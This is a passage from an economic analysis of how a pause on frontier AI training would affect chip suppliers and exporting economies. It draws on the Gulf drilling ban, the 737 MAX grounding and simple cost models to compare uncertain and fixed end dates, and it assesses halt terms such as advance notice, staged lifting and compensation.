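| Boeing's statement | Approval expected | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Early in the fourth quarter of 2019 | About 3 months | 16 months |
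| November 2019 | Possibly December 2019 | About 1 month | 12 months |
| January 2020 | Mid-2020 | About 5 months | 10 months |

The pandemic may have lengthened the last of these waits, but the two dates Boeing gave in 2019 had passed before it began. In December 2019 the FAA told Boeing it was concerned that the company was still pursuing an unrealistic schedule. Boeing had a strong interest in getting the MAX back into service early, so suppliers had reason to treat its dates with caution. Chip suppliers would have the same reason to be cautious about a restart date from an AI lab that was waiting for permission to train.

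By mid-December Boeing had about 400 aircraft in storage. On 16 December it announced that it would stop production in January. Its main stated reasons were that approval had slipped into 2020, that the timing and conditions of the return to service were uncertain, and that it wanted to deliver the stored aircraft first. Suppliers therefore had only a few weeks' notice of the stop, although Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, had warned in July that a longer delay might force a temporary shutdown.

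A series of short delays can be more expensive than one long, expected delay. In the earlier invented example, a supplier paid 5 a month to keep a line ready, or 1 a month plus 40 to mothball and reopen it. If it knew that a halt would last 20 months, it would mothball the line and spend 60. If at each review it expected training to resume within three months, it would keep the line ready throughout and spend 100. Boeing's position was more complicated because it was still producing, but it also repeatedly planned for a shorter halt than the one that occurred.

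### Spirit AeroSystems before and after March 2020

Spirit AeroSystems of Wichita, Kansas, built the MAX's fuselage and earned more than half its revenue from the aircraft. When Boeing slowed production to 42 aircraft a month, it agreed that Spirit would keep building 52 fuselages a month and store the surplus. This kept Spirit's workers and suppliers busy in preparation for a restart that seemed near. At ten extra fuselages a month, the surplus over eight and a half months comes to about 85.

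The arrangement ended when Boeing stopped production. On 10 January 2020 Spirit announced that it would lay off about 2,800 workers in Wichita, roughly a fifth of its workforce there. Spirit said Boeing had not told it how long the stoppage would last or how many fuselages Boeing would need that year. The share of workers laid off was similar to the share of rig workers who lost their jobs or left the Gulf region in 2010. Spirit made the cuts within days of stopping work on the MAX, whereas drilling contractors kept most of their crews through months without work because they expected the ban to end by December.

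In February 2020 Boeing agreed to pay Spirit $225 million and gave it more time to repay an earlier advance of $123 million. The payment helped Spirit stay ready for a restart, but most of it was an advance on later deliveries rather than compensation for lost sales. Spirit planned to deliver 216 sets of MAX parts in 2020 and did not expect to return to 52 sets a month until late 2022.

That February plan is the best measure of the grounding's effect on Spirit without the pandemic. At 52 a month, Spirit would have made 624 sets in a year, 408 more than planned. Boeing cut the plan to 125 sets in May and 72 in June, as air travel collapsed and the grounding continued. About three-quarters of the total reduction, 408 out of 552, was in Spirit's plans before the pandemic reached most airlines. Part of the later cut may have come from the grounding too, since Boeing had expected approval by the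 middle of the year.

Suppliers with other business were better protected. General Electric, whose joint venture makes the MAX's engines, put the cost to its 2019 cash flow at about $1.4 billion, a large sum but easier for a much bigger company to absorb. Boeing said in December 2019 that it planned no layoffs as a result of the stoppage and would reassign many of the affected workers, but Spirit had far fewer other jobs to move people into.

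The recovery is weak evidence of how suppliers would fare after a halt in normal times, because it took place during the pandemic. Boeing restarted production at a slow pace on 27 May 2020, and when the FAA lifted the grounding in November, many airlines had more aircraft than they could use. Spirit's heavy full-year losses for 2020 and its later job cuts were due at least as much to the pandemic as to the MAX.

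### Comparing rigs and aircraft with chips

Rig owners could tow idle rigs to another country. Chip suppliers cannot move their plants, but they could ship chips abroad if only one country halted training and still allowed exports. The Gulf ban resembles that kind of halt more than a global one. Transocean warned that rigs leaving the Gulf could lower day rates worldwide, and chips diverted from training to inference could similarly lower prices in the inference market. A packaging line built for one AI chip would be in much the same position as Spirit's fuselage line.

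A more important difference is that stored chips would go out of date. Nvidia would release at least one new generation of chips, and probably two, during a 20-month training halt. Boeing's parked aircraft needed maintenance and new software but did not go out of date. The government expected the drilling ban to delay oil production without permanently reducing it, because the oil would still be in the ground.

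Slow permits would hurt chip suppliers more than they hurt rig owners, because chips become outdated faster. A rig that worked in May 2010 could do the same job in March 2011, but chips made for the official end of a halt might be a generation old by the time the first permit was issued. If new chips come out yearly, a 137-day ban that starts at a random time has about a 38 per cent chance of including a release. Adding a 139-day wait for the first permit raises the chance to about 76 per cent.

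Customers' willingness to wait also differed. Oil companies still held their Gulf leases, and high oil prices gave them a reason to return. Noble had all five of its active deepwater Gulf rigs back on full rates during 2011, according to Offshore's *Gulf of Mexico E&P activity rising slowly but surely*. Airlines that wanted an alternative to the MAX faced a wait of several years at Airbus, Boeing's only large rival. The owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 MAX aircraft in June 2019, but the Saudi airline flyadeal switched to Airbus the next month.

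The chip shortage of 2026 would have a similar effect at first, because a customer that cancelled an order might struggle to get chips elsewhere. But chip suppliers would probably recover a smaller share of their delayed sales than drilling contractors did, because some training runs would be skipped for good and cloud companies are developing their own processors. The 737 MAX halt doesn't provide a firm figure for that share, because the pandemic had changed what airlines wanted by the time they could buy the aircraft again.

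## When uncertainty about the end date costs more than extra months of halt

Drilling contractors and Boeing's suppliers did not know when their halts would end, and the halts also lasted longer than they had planned for. The two cases therefore can't show how much of the loss came from uncertainty and how much from the extra months. A small model with invented numbers can separate the two effects.

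### One supplier, two kinds of halt

Suppose a chip supplier earns 30 a month in normal times and nothing during a halt. It can pay 10 a month to keep its production line ready, or a total of 60 to mothball the line and later reopen it, but restarting a mothballed line takes six months. The model ignores interest for now.

The first case assumes that sales missed during the halt never come back. If the supplier knows the halt will last 12 months, it loses 360 in earnings. It mothballs the line at a cost of 60, because keeping it ready would cost 120, and begins the restart in month 6. Its total loss is 420.

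Now suppose the halt has the same chance of lifting every month and lasts 12 months on average. The supplier still loses an average of 360 in earnings during the halt. Mothballing the line would add 240 to that loss, made up of a cost of 60 and 180 in lost earnings while the line restarted after the halt. Keeping the line ready adds only 120 on average, so the supplier does that and loses an average of 480 in total.

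A halt known in advance to last 14 months would also cost 480 (14 × 30, plus 60 for mothballing), so not knowing the end date costs as much as two extra months of halt.

The result changes greatly if buyers make 90 per cent of their missed purchases once the halt ends. Each month of halt then costs the supplier only 3 in lost earnings. We also assume that a supplier whose line is still closed when training resumes permanently loses those orders to rivals.

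| | All halt-period sales lost | 90 per cent made later |
|---|---|---|
| Certain halt of 12 months | 420 | 96 |
| Uncertain halt averaging 12 months | 480 | 156 |
| Certain halt that costs as much as the uncertain one | 14 months | 32 months |

Uncertainty adds 60 in both columns, because the supplier pays 120 to keep its line ready instead of 60 to mothball it. What changes is the cost of one more month of halt. At 30 a month, 60 is the cost of two months, and at 3 a month it is the cost of 20. If r is the share of sales that buyers make later, uncertainty is worth

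60 / (30 × (1 − r)) months.

That comes to 4 months if half the sales return and 6.7 months if 70 per cent do. It exceeds the halt's average length of 12 months only if more than 83 per cent return.

Even at 90 per cent, uncertainty adds 60 to the supplier's loss, less than the 96 it would lose from the halt anyway. The supplier would accept 20 more months of halt in exchange for a firm end date, but only because each extra month costs it little.

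Nobody has measured what share of chip sales would return after a halt. Labs would skip some training runs, so 90 per cent looks high for a halt of a year or more. It could be right for a short halt during a shortage, when buyers want to keep their place in the queue.

The assumption about rivals matters too. If buyers also waited for the supplier to reopen, 90 per cent of the sales missed during the restart would return. Mothballing would then cost 60 + 18 = 78, so the supplier would mothball even without an end date. It would lose 114 in total, as much as in a halt known in advance to last 18 months, so uncertainty would add only as much to its losses as six extra months of halt.

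Stokey points out that a company can postpone a project only if rivals are unlikely to take it first. A chip supplier has to keep its production line ready during a halt mainly because another supplier might. If all of them mothballed their lines, none could take the early orders, and each would lose less by restarting late.

### Learning the date early

The extra 60 is the net result of two effects that work against each other. Suppose someone told the supplier on the first day how long the uncertain halt would last. It would keep the line ready for any halt shorter than six months and mothball it for a longer one. On average it would spend

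10 × 12 × (1 − e^(−6/12)) = 47.2,

which is 12.8 less than the 60 it spends in a halt certain to last 12 months. Variation in length saves money here because closing the line caps the cost of a long halt. But the supplier does not know the length, so it spends 120 instead of 47.2. Ignorance costs it 72.8, and 72.8 − 12.8 gives the 60.

A wide range of possible lengths therefore doesn't raise the supplier's average loss if it soon learns which one it faces. Suppose a halt is equally likely to last 3 or 21 months. The supplier keeps its line ready for the first three months at a cost of 30. If the halt continues, the supplier knows that 18 months remain, so it mothballs the line for another 60 and times the restart to the end of the halt. It spends either 30 or 90, an average of 60, which is the same as in a halt known from the start to last 12 months.

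The choice between keeping a production line ready and mothballing it closely resembles what computer scientists call the ski-rental problem. In the version used in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026), a skier who doesn't know how many days the skiing will last can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for a fixed price. Keeping the line ready is like renting, and mothballing it is like buying.

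According to *Online Financial Algorithms Competitive Analysis* (2012), a skier who faces a constant chance of the season ending should never buy skis if renting for a season of average length costs no more than buying. For the chip supplier, mothballing the line without a known end date costs 240, the same as keeping it ready for 24 months. The supplier should therefore keep the line ready if halts average less than 24 months and mothball it at once if they average more. It has no reason to switch partway through, because the expected time remaining is the same however long the halt has lasted.

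A supplier may be unwilling to assign probabilities to end dates. A skier who doesn't know when the season will end can rent until the rent adds up to the purchase price and then buy, which never costs more than twice what a skier who knew the date would pay. The supplier's best guarantee is weaker, at five times what a rival who knew the date would spend. It gets this by keeping the line ready for six months and then mothballing it, which in the worst case costs 60 + 60 + 180 = 300 when the rival spends 60.

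Even a little information about the end date can improve a worst-case guarantee. In *Ski Rental with Uniform Stochastic Signals* (Cardas, Perotin and Simon, 2026), the skier receives one signal at a random moment between the first day of the season and the last. The signal's arrival time is the only information it provides, but it cuts the best worst-case ratio from 2 to about 1.48. To use the signal, the skier must know how its timing relates to the length of the season. A hearing or progress report would help a chip supplier in this way only if its date depended on when the halt would end.

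### Half of the runs approved

Under run-by-run approval, the supplier keeps part of its market. Suppose regulators block half of demand, buyers make 90 per cent of the blocked purchases later, and the supplier keeps its idle capacity ready. The supplier then loses 1.5 a month in earnings and pays 5 a month to keep half a line ready, for a total of 6.5 a month.

At that rate, approvals cost the supplier more than the certain 12-month halt (96) from month 15 and more than the uncertain one (156) after 24 months. The 24-month figure doesn't depend on how many sales return, because the supplier loses half as much per month as it would in an uncertain halt and so takes twice as long to lose the same amount. If regulators blocked only 30 per cent of demand, it would take 40 months.

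This comparison may understate the losses from the halts, since a permit system could follow one of them, as it did in the Gulf. It may also overstate the losses from permits, because a supplier that became sure half its capacity would stay idle could mothball that half at a one-time cost of 30. It would then lose only 1.5 a month, and its total loss would stay below 96 until month 44. A supplier could therefore be better off with a stable approval rate than with a slightly higher one that might change at any time.

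### Changing the assumptions

The next table keeps the 90 per cent return of sales except where it gives another figure.

| Change to the example | Certain halt | Uncertain halt | Equally costly certain halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 156 | 32 months |
| Halt averages 6 months | 78 | 78 | 6 months |
| Halt averages 24 months | 132 | 312 | 84 months |
| Keeping ready costs 5 a month | 96 | 96 | 12 months |
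| Restart takes one month | 96 | 126 | 22 months |
| 70 per cent of sales return | 168 | 228 | 19 months |
| 90 per cent return after a certain halt, 80 per cent after an uncertain one | 96 | 192 | 44 months |

As in the earlier idle-line example, uncertainty costs nothing if the supplier would keep its line ready anyway. It costs the most, 180, when halts average 24 months or longer and the supplier misses six months of sales during the restart.

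The loss does not depend on the restart taking exactly six months. With a 12-month average, the supplier keeps its line ready if a restart would take more than two months, so the loss stays at 156 for any restart longer than that. Electronic Specifier's *The process of restarting a semiconductor facility* carries a first-hand account from NXP, a Dutch chip maker whose two plants in Austin, Texas, lost all power and water in February 2021. Several weeks later, NXP was still describing its first steps back to production. Like Renesas after its fire, it had kept its staff.

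The last row of the table is the first where uncertainty costs as much as the certain halt. It adds 96 to a loss of 96, because buyers who can't see an end date make a smaller share of their missed purchases later. The difference in that share is a modest ten percentage points. If buyers react at least that strongly, the claim that uncertainty can cost more than the halt holds in money as well as in months.

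An uncertain halt can still cost less than a certain one if it is short enough. If 90 per cent of sales return, an uncertain halt costs 13 a month, so one that averages less than about 7.4 months costs less on average than a halt known to last 12 months, which costs 96. Even an uncertain halt that averages 12 months has a 46 per cent chance of ending early enough to cost less than 96. Its average cost is high because it sometimes lasts much longer.

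A fixed date is usually worth having even if the government may break it. Suppose the supplier reopens its line for month 12 and learns that day of a six-month extension. It pays 60 to keep the line ready and loses another 18 in earnings, which brings the total cost of the halt to 174. A halt with an unreliable date costs more on average than one with no date only if the chance of an extension is above 77 per cent.

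The model leaves out new factories and stored chips. Uncertainty about the end date can delay a factory for years, but in the stored-chip example a random end date was sometimes better than a known one.

It also leaves out closing for good. *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, a theoretical study of companies that can produce, mothball or quit, finds that mothballing is worthwhile only if prices are uncertain enough and tend upwards strongly enough. A company close to quitting may keep producing at a loss, then mothball if the price rises or quit if it falls. A chip supplier that saw little chance of training resuming might therefore skip mothballing and sell its machines.

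### Why discounting favours a random date

The main objection to this argument is that, under ordinary discounting, a future payment is worth more when its date is uncertain than when the date is fixed at the same average. Suppose a buyer has promised to pay 100 on the day a halt lifts. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, the promise is worth 81.9 today if the halt will lift in exactly two years. If the halt instead has a constant chance of lifting at any moment and lasts two years on average, the promise is worth 83.3.

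The two figures come from e^(−0.1 × 2) = 0.819 for a fixed date and 1 / (1 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.833 for a random one. The promise is worth more with a random date because each further year of delay reduces its value by less. A supplier therefore gains more from being paid a year early than it loses from being paid a year late. For example, an even chance of payment in one year or three makes the promise worth 82.3.

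A supplier owed a fixed sum when the halt lifts should therefore prefer the random date, by about 1.8 per cent, which is small compared with the cost of keeping a line ready. The model's supplier does better with a known date, because its backlog of deferred orders grows with every month of halt, so the largest payments arrive after the longest waits. If the halt is known to last 12 months, deferred sales of 324 are worth 293 today. If its length is random with the same average, they are worth only 268.

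If every item in the example is discounted at 10 per cent and mothballing is paid for at the start, the certain halt costs about 109 and the uncertain one about 169. The difference of about 60 is nearly the same as before.

Discounting matters much more for the comparison in months. The supplier has to wait for its deferred sales, so each extra month of certain halt costs it between 5 and 7, rather than 3 without discounting. A certain halt of about 22 months then costs the same as the uncertain one, so the uncertainty is equivalent to 10 extra months of certain halt instead of 20. If no sales return, it is equivalent to little more than one month. Chip companies often need a return of around 10 per cent on risky investments, so the lower figures are more realistic.

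DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, offered people real payments on certain or random dates. Standard discounting theory predicts that people will always choose the random date when the prize and the average wait are the same, but almost all of the subjects chose the certain date at least once.

Chesson and Viscusi (2003), in *Commonalities in time and ambiguity aversion for long-term risks*, found that many of the business owners and managers they questioned disliked not knowing when an outcome would come. These respondents also tended to dislike unclear probabilities in questions about storm damage. An open-ended halt would present managers with both kinds of uncertainty. They might hold more cash or cut investment further than the model implies, although a dislike of uncertainty is not itself a financial loss.

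### Uncertainty or a longer expected halt

The comparison so far assumes that halts with known and uncertain end dates have the same average length, but suppliers would probably expect a real open-ended ban to last longer than one with a known end date.

Suppose 90 per cent of sales return and there is no discounting. The supplier loses 96 in a halt fixed at 12 months and 312 in an open-ended halt that averages 24. How much of the 216 increase is due to the extra year and how much to the uncertain end date depends on which change is made first. Lengthening the fixed halt to 24 months would add 36, and then removing its end date would add 180. If the end date were removed first, that would add 60, and the extra year would add 156.

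Uncertainty therefore accounts for between 60 and 180 of the 216. No single figure in that range is correct, because a longer halt makes it more expensive to stay ready for an unknown end date, so the effects of length and uncertainty can't be fully separated. If no sales return, the open-ended halt costs 540 more than the one with a known end date, but uncertainty still accounts for only 60 to 180 of that, and length accounts for most of it.

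The trade war between the United States and China offers some evidence from real exporters. *Trade war and peace* (Alessandria, Khan and colleagues, 2025) compares American imports of Chinese goods whose tariffs rose a lot with imports of goods whose tariffs rose less. It uses the fall in trade, and a model in which Chinese companies must invest to enter the American market and stay in it, to infer how likely exporters thought it was each year that tariffs would return to normal.

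That chance fell from 74.5 per cent in 2019 to about 21 per cent by 2023. The expected length of the trade war rose from 1.4 years at the end of Donald Trump's first term to 4.8 years under Joe Biden, while the average tariff stayed the same. Imports of the most affected goods levelled off for a time after the first shock, then fell further as exporters gave up hope of a quick end.

Alessandria and colleagues also simulated a trade war that never ends. American imports from China eventually settle about 39 per cent below their level before the war if exporters always see a 21 per cent yearly chance of peace, and about 53 per cent below it if exporters are certain that the war is permanent. Tariffs are the same in both cases. Exporters did better when the end was uncertain because some of them kept investing in the American market in the hope of peace.

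This is a reason not to blame uncertainty for everything that goes wrong in an open-ended halt. It doesn't show whether uncertainty about the end date costs a chip supplier more than extra months of halt, because nobody simulated a trade war with a known end date and the same expected length. The exporters' beliefs are also model estimates, not survey answers.

The same beliefs would have been expensive for the chip supplier. In 2019 and 2020, it would have expected a wait of less than 24 months and kept its line ready, at a cost of 240. By 2021, the yearly chance of peace had dropped to 35 per cent, which implies a wait of almost three years, so it would have mothballed the line. Mothballing would have cost another 60 and a late restart 180, for a total of 480. That is eight times what a supplier would have spent if it had known from the start that the wait would be long.

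Fear of a second halt can also limit the recovery. In the tariff simulations, if the tariffs end but exporters still see a 14 per cent chance each year that they will return, imports recover to their old level. If exporters are sure the tariffs won't return, imports rise about 21 per cent above that level. Some of the difference comes from a lower expected tariff and some from greater certainty, and the simulations don't separate the two.

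An experiment on companies in New Zealand separated the effect of uncertainty from that of expected growth. In *The Effect of Macroeconomic Uncertainty on Firm Decisions*, Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2022) gave randomly chosen firms different information about economic growth forecasts and how uncertain they were. Six months later, firms that had become more uncertain had cut prices, jobs and investment compared with their earlier plans. Their sales had fallen, and they had become less likely to open new facilities.

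This is the best evidence that uncertainty does damage even when the average outlook is no worse. However, it concerns the general economy over six months and is little help in estimating how many extra months of halt would hurt a chip maker as much as the uncertainty does.

### From suppliers to exporting economies

Chips made up 51.8 per cent of South Korea's exports in November 2026, or $62.98 billion out of $121.64 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. The share was about 28 per cent a year earlier, based on the growth rates in Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Exports equal about half of the country's economy, according to Xinhua, though part of their value comes from imported machines and materials.

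Taiwan depends on the same demand. Its government expects economic growth of 13.28 per cent in 2026, the fastest since 1978, and 6.51 per cent in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand*, 2026). The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research found the gains concentrated among AI-related suppliers (EconoTimes, *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand*, 2026).

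A country's loss differs from the sum of its suppliers' losses because some of what a supplier spends in a halt is income for other people in the same country. If wages make up 6 of the 10 a month spent on keeping a line ready, the staff receive an average of 72 in an uncertain halt averaging 12 months. In a halt known in advance to last 12 months, the supplier mothballs the line, and many of the staff go without pay until the restart begins in month 6.

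The uncertain halt costs the supplier 60 more, but its workers may be better off. Keeping them idle is a loss to the country only if they could have found other useful work. Once the expected halt passes 24 months, the model's supplier closes the line, so workers lose their pay and shareholders lose their profits. The country also loses six months of exports after the halt ends.

Deferred sales are worth less to an economy than to a large company. A company with plenty of cash can wait a year for 90 per cent of its revenue, but a dismissed technician can't recover a year's wages when orders return, and a small parts maker may have gone bankrupt by then. If only half of a country's loss in each month of halt came back later, an extra cost of 60 from uncertainty would equal the country's loss from 4 more months of halt, compared with 20 months for the supplier. The claim that uncertainty matters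 more than length is therefore weaker for exporting economies than for exporting companies.

Investment has the opposite effect. Taiwan's forecast depends on companies' spending on plants and equipment as well as on exports. If an open-ended halt made suppliers postpone new plants, builders and engineers would lose work long before those plants could have sold anything. Imported machines make up much of a chip plant's cost, so domestic income would fall by less than investment.

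A drop in chip prices would reduce exports even if no production line stopped. *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026) attributes part of South Korea's record exports in November to memory prices. The contract price of one common DRAM chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November. With quantity unchanged, a 20 per cent fall from November's average chip export price would cut the country's exports by $12.6 billion a month, or about 10 per cent of the total. Company profits and tax receipts would fall first, and jobs would be lost only if prices stayed low. Foreign shareholders would bear some of the loss.

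A country with many unrelated export industries could absorb this more easily, for the same reason that a supplier is safer with many independent permits. Korea Pro's *South Korea’s AI export boom begins to spread beyond semiconductor makers* (2026) describes some movement in that direction, and South Korean exports other than chips grew by 35 per cent in the year to November. But that figure includes computer exports, which rose fivefold because of data centres' demand for storage drives, and a training halt could hit chips and storage drives together. Without computers, growth was about 22 per cent, which still includes an 87 per cent rise in oil products in a year of high oil prices.

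If a halt weakened the South Korean won, carmakers and steel companies could sell more abroad, which might offset some of South Korea's losses. Merendino and Monacelli (2026), in *Tariffs, Uncertainty, and the Exchange Rate*, found that the dollar's response to American tariffs depends on people's uncertainty about how long the trade regime will last. The won could also react both to a halt and to doubts about its length, although their evidence comes from the country imposing the tariffs and not from its suppliers.

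Both governments have heard arguments for relying less on chips. Economists at the October meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank urged Taiwan to use the boom to diversify (Focus Taiwan, *Economists see AI boom sustaining Taiwan growth, urge diversification*, 2026). South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, promised to develop sources of growth beyond chips and to narrow the gap between large and small companies (The Korea Times, *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales*, 2026).

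If the smaller firms that clean, repair and supply chip lines ran out of money and closed during a halt of unknown length, a large supplier that had paid every month to stay ready might still be unable to restart on the day training resumed.

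## Halt terms that would reduce supplier losses, and what they would cost

A government or treaty could reduce these losses by changing how a halt ends, without shortening it. Some terms would cost taxpayers nothing, but most would reduce the safety the halt was meant to provide.

### Notice before lifting

In the last section's model, a halt that averaged 12 months and could end on any day cost the supplier 156, with 36 from missed sales and 120 from keeping the production line ready. Suppose the government instead promises six months' notice before lifting the halt, which is how long a mothballed line takes to restart. The supplier can then close the line on the first day and start reopening it when the end date is announced. This costs 60 instead of 120, so the total loss falls to 96, the same as in a halt fixed at 12 months.

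Nobody knows the end date at the outset under this rule either. But the supplier would close the line whether the halt had eight or thirty months left, so it doesn't need to know the end date until it has to begin the restart.

The figure of 96 applies if the six-month notice period falls within the 12 months. Officials might prefer to start the notice period only after developers had met the lifting condition. The halt would then average 18 months and cost the supplier 60 + 18 × 3 = 114.

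| Notice | Average halt | Loss if 90 per cent of sales return | Loss if no sales return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 156 | 480 |
| Four months, within the halt | 12 months | 156 | 480 |
| Five months, within the halt | 12 months | 126 | 450 |
| Six months, within the halt | 12 months | 96 | 420 |
| Six months, added to the halt | 18 months | 114 | 600 |

Advance notice can therefore leave the supplier worse off if it prolongs the halt by six months. In that case, it helps only if the supplier later recovers more than two-thirds of the missed sales.

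Four months' notice saves the supplier nothing here, because a mothballed line would still miss two months of sales and the supplier would lose no more by keeping it ready. In a halt that averages 24 months, each month of notice saves the supplier 30, up to a total of 180.

The government might also withdraw a notice, for example after an accident at a lab. A supplier that had already reopened its line would have to pay another 60 to close and reopen it. If the halt still averaged 12 months, the supplier would be better off with notice than without it as long as officials withdrew fewer than half of their notices.

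Notice would also change what suppliers keep in stock. With six months' notice, a supplier could start making new chips on the day of the announcement and sell its old ones for inference instead of letting them age in storage. Six months is too short to help with a factory that takes three years to build.

### Chips stockpiled for the first day

AI labs could also use the notice period to order chips and prepare their data and code, then start their largest runs as soon as the ban ended. Suppliers would welcome the orders, but regulators would face many very large runs at once.

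In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause during which computing power keeps growing. Computing power doubles every six months in the paper's scenario, so a lab that pauses for a year restarts with four times as much. The scenario covers 18 months of rapid progress, from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

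The extra computing power does not always increase the danger, because a lab that moves faster after a pause spends less time with each intermediate model, and each carries some risk while in use. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start of the period still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, but the same pause raises it if it begins after about month 13. These results assume that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, the catch-up could add to the risk even after an early pause.

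Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, supports a ban on superintelligence but sees the same problem. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of a July 2026 interview, Ord worries that chips could accumulate during a moratorium and that many developers could wait just below the permitted limit, ready to race when the moratorium ends. One of Ord's suggestions is to extend the restrictions to the few companies that make crucial chip-making equipment. That would keep the stockpile small, but suppliers would lose chip sales for inference as well as for training.

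### Lifting in stages

Regulators could limit a rush on the first day after a halt by allowing medium-sized training runs before large ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a ban on training above a set amount of computing power, with monitoring built into the hardware. Regulators could lift such a ban by raising the threshold in steps.

Suppose the halt in the idle-line model is lifted in two steps. The first restores a third of training demand after 12 months on average, and the second restores the rest exactly six months later. Keeping a third of its capacity ready costs the supplier 40, and mothballing the other two-thirds costs another 40. Missed sales cost it 36 before the first step and 12 between the two, for a total of 128. The supplier loses 156 if everything resumes without warning. It loses less with two steps because the first gives it notice of the second, so the saving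 depends on the second step arriving on time.

A threshold based on computing power can become outdated during the ban, because better methods let developers do more with the same number of chips. The regime in *The Closing Window* therefore also restricts research that would weaken the limit. If those restrictions failed, officials might have to lower the threshold just when suppliers expected them to raise it.

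*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes stages based on how labs use their chips. The first would be a temporary pause, perhaps enforced by requiring labs to use all their computing to run models for customers. Next, labs might have to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing to customers and at least 25 per cent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for anything else. The government would adjust these shares as it measured what new models could do. Chip suppliers would probably prefer this approach, because it sets no limit on how many chips a lab may own.

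### Lifting criteria and review dates

Published criteria for lifting the halt would mainly affect factory plans. If a government named the tests that developers had to pass and released the results, suppliers could approve each phase of a plant as the results improved.

But even with a precise criterion, suppliers could misjudge the length of the delay by years. One rule in Gan's scenario caps the monthly chance of catastrophe and requires labs to slow down until they can stay below the cap. This delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if half as productive, and 52 months if a quarter as productive. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan took the scenario's main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments.

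A fixed end date has the opposite problem, because it may arrive before the safety work is finished. In the same scenario, a year-long pause spent on safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 20 per cent if the research is as productive as assumed. If the research fails, training still resumes on the fixed date, with most of the danger remaining.

Labs might also learn to pass the tests without making their models safer. Lifland and colleagues suggest keeping some capability tests private to make this harder. Private tests would also be harder for suppliers to track, although a regulator could publish the scores and keep the questions secret. Ideally, Lifland and colleagues would cap risk, for example at a 1 per cent chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe per company per month. They acknowledge that assessing such risks is subjective. Suppliers would therefore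 have to predict the assessors' opinions.

Limits on computing are easier to measure, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers them fairly easy to game and recommends combining them with safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. A government that discovered gaming would probably rewrite its criteria, and suppliers that had planned around the old ones would have to revise their plans.

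Scheduled reviews would reduce losses on idle lines as well as on factories, but the best schedule for one is not the best for the other. A halt that can end only at a yearly review, with an even chance each time, lasts 24 months on average. The supplier mothballs its line after each review that extends the halt and reopens it in time for the next one, at a cost of 60 a year. Its total loss is 120 + 72 = 192, compared with 312 if a halt of the same average length could end on any day.

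With a review every six months, the supplier would have to begin reopening its line as soon as it had closed it, so mothballing would save nothing. But more frequent news is better for a factory, as the earlier example showed. Quarterly progress reports and a single possible lifting date each year would provide frequent news while leaving enough time between lifting dates that mothballing could save money.

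That arrangement could keep a ban in force for months after developers had met its condition. If this added six months to the average halt, the supplier's loss would be 240, still well below 312. Labs and their customers would bear the other losses from the delay.

### Deadlines for permit decisions

Under run-by-run approval, a deadline for permit decisions would limit how long a supplier had to reserve chips for a waiting lab. If a new generation comes out each year and cuts the price of an older chip from 100 to 20, as in the stock example, a two-month wait has a one-in-six chance of including a release, and the expected loss is about 13 per chip. A six-month wait has a one-in-two chance, and the expected loss is 40 per chip.

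The law would also have to say what happens when officials miss the deadline. Automatic approval would protect suppliers best, but a lab could then begin a dangerous run because a regulator was short of staff. With automatic refusal, the supplier would at least know when it could sell the chips to someone else. The lab would probably apply again, though, and total demand would be no easier to predict.

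An extendable deadline, like the waiting period in the law Amodei proposes, protects suppliers less. If extensions were common, suppliers would plan for the longer period.

### Compensation and purchase guarantees

A government could also pay suppliers for some of their losses. The effect on their decisions would depend on what it paid for.

In the stock example, where a chip costs 40 to make and the halt averages 36 months, a chip made for stock has an expected value of 42.7, so making it is barely profitable. If the government promises to buy every chip left after 12 months for 60, the expected value rises to about 71. This gives the supplier a strong reason to keep producing chips that nobody needs yet, so the stockpile grows. Taxpayers lose about 29 per chip on average.

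Paying suppliers to keep their lines ready would not add to the stockpile, but it could be expensive. In the idle-line model, if a halt lasts 36 months on average and ends without notice, mothballing a line costs the supplier 120 less than keeping it ready, so the government would have to pay at least 120 to keep it ready. With six months' notice of the halt's end, the supplier could reopen the same line on time for 60, which it would pay itself.

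Payments to small firms are easier to justify. If keeping a repair company in business costs 1 a month and its closure would delay a restart by two months, spending 12 over a year protects 60 in earnings. Nvidia has high profit margins, so it would have a much weaker claim on public money.

Whether to protect investors depends partly on what the halt is for. Ord thinks a long moratorium could discourage speculative investment and so become easier to maintain. Compensation would weaken that effect. Leicht, however, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that AI is now developing under fairly favourable conditions, which depend on investments continuing to pay off. In Leicht's view, others might take over if investors lose money once, and computing, money and talent would eventually gather elsewhere if only the United States stops. Leicht opposes a pause for these reasons and does not discuss compensation,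 but the argument implies that protecting investors could have some public benefit.

Leicht also doubts that politicians would wait for the details. In Leicht's view, the bill most likely to pass would reflect what a broad anti-AI coalition could quickly agree on before an election. Such a bill could leave out details such as notice periods and review dates. An agency could add them later, but by then suppliers would already have cancelled orders and closed production lines.

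### Whether suppliers would believe an end date

A fixed term helps suppliers only if they trust it. If the government renews a six-month ban half the time and announces each decision on the last day, the ban lasts 12 months on average. The supplier never has enough warning to close its line and reopen it in time, so it keeps the line ready and loses 156, the same as in the open-ended halt.

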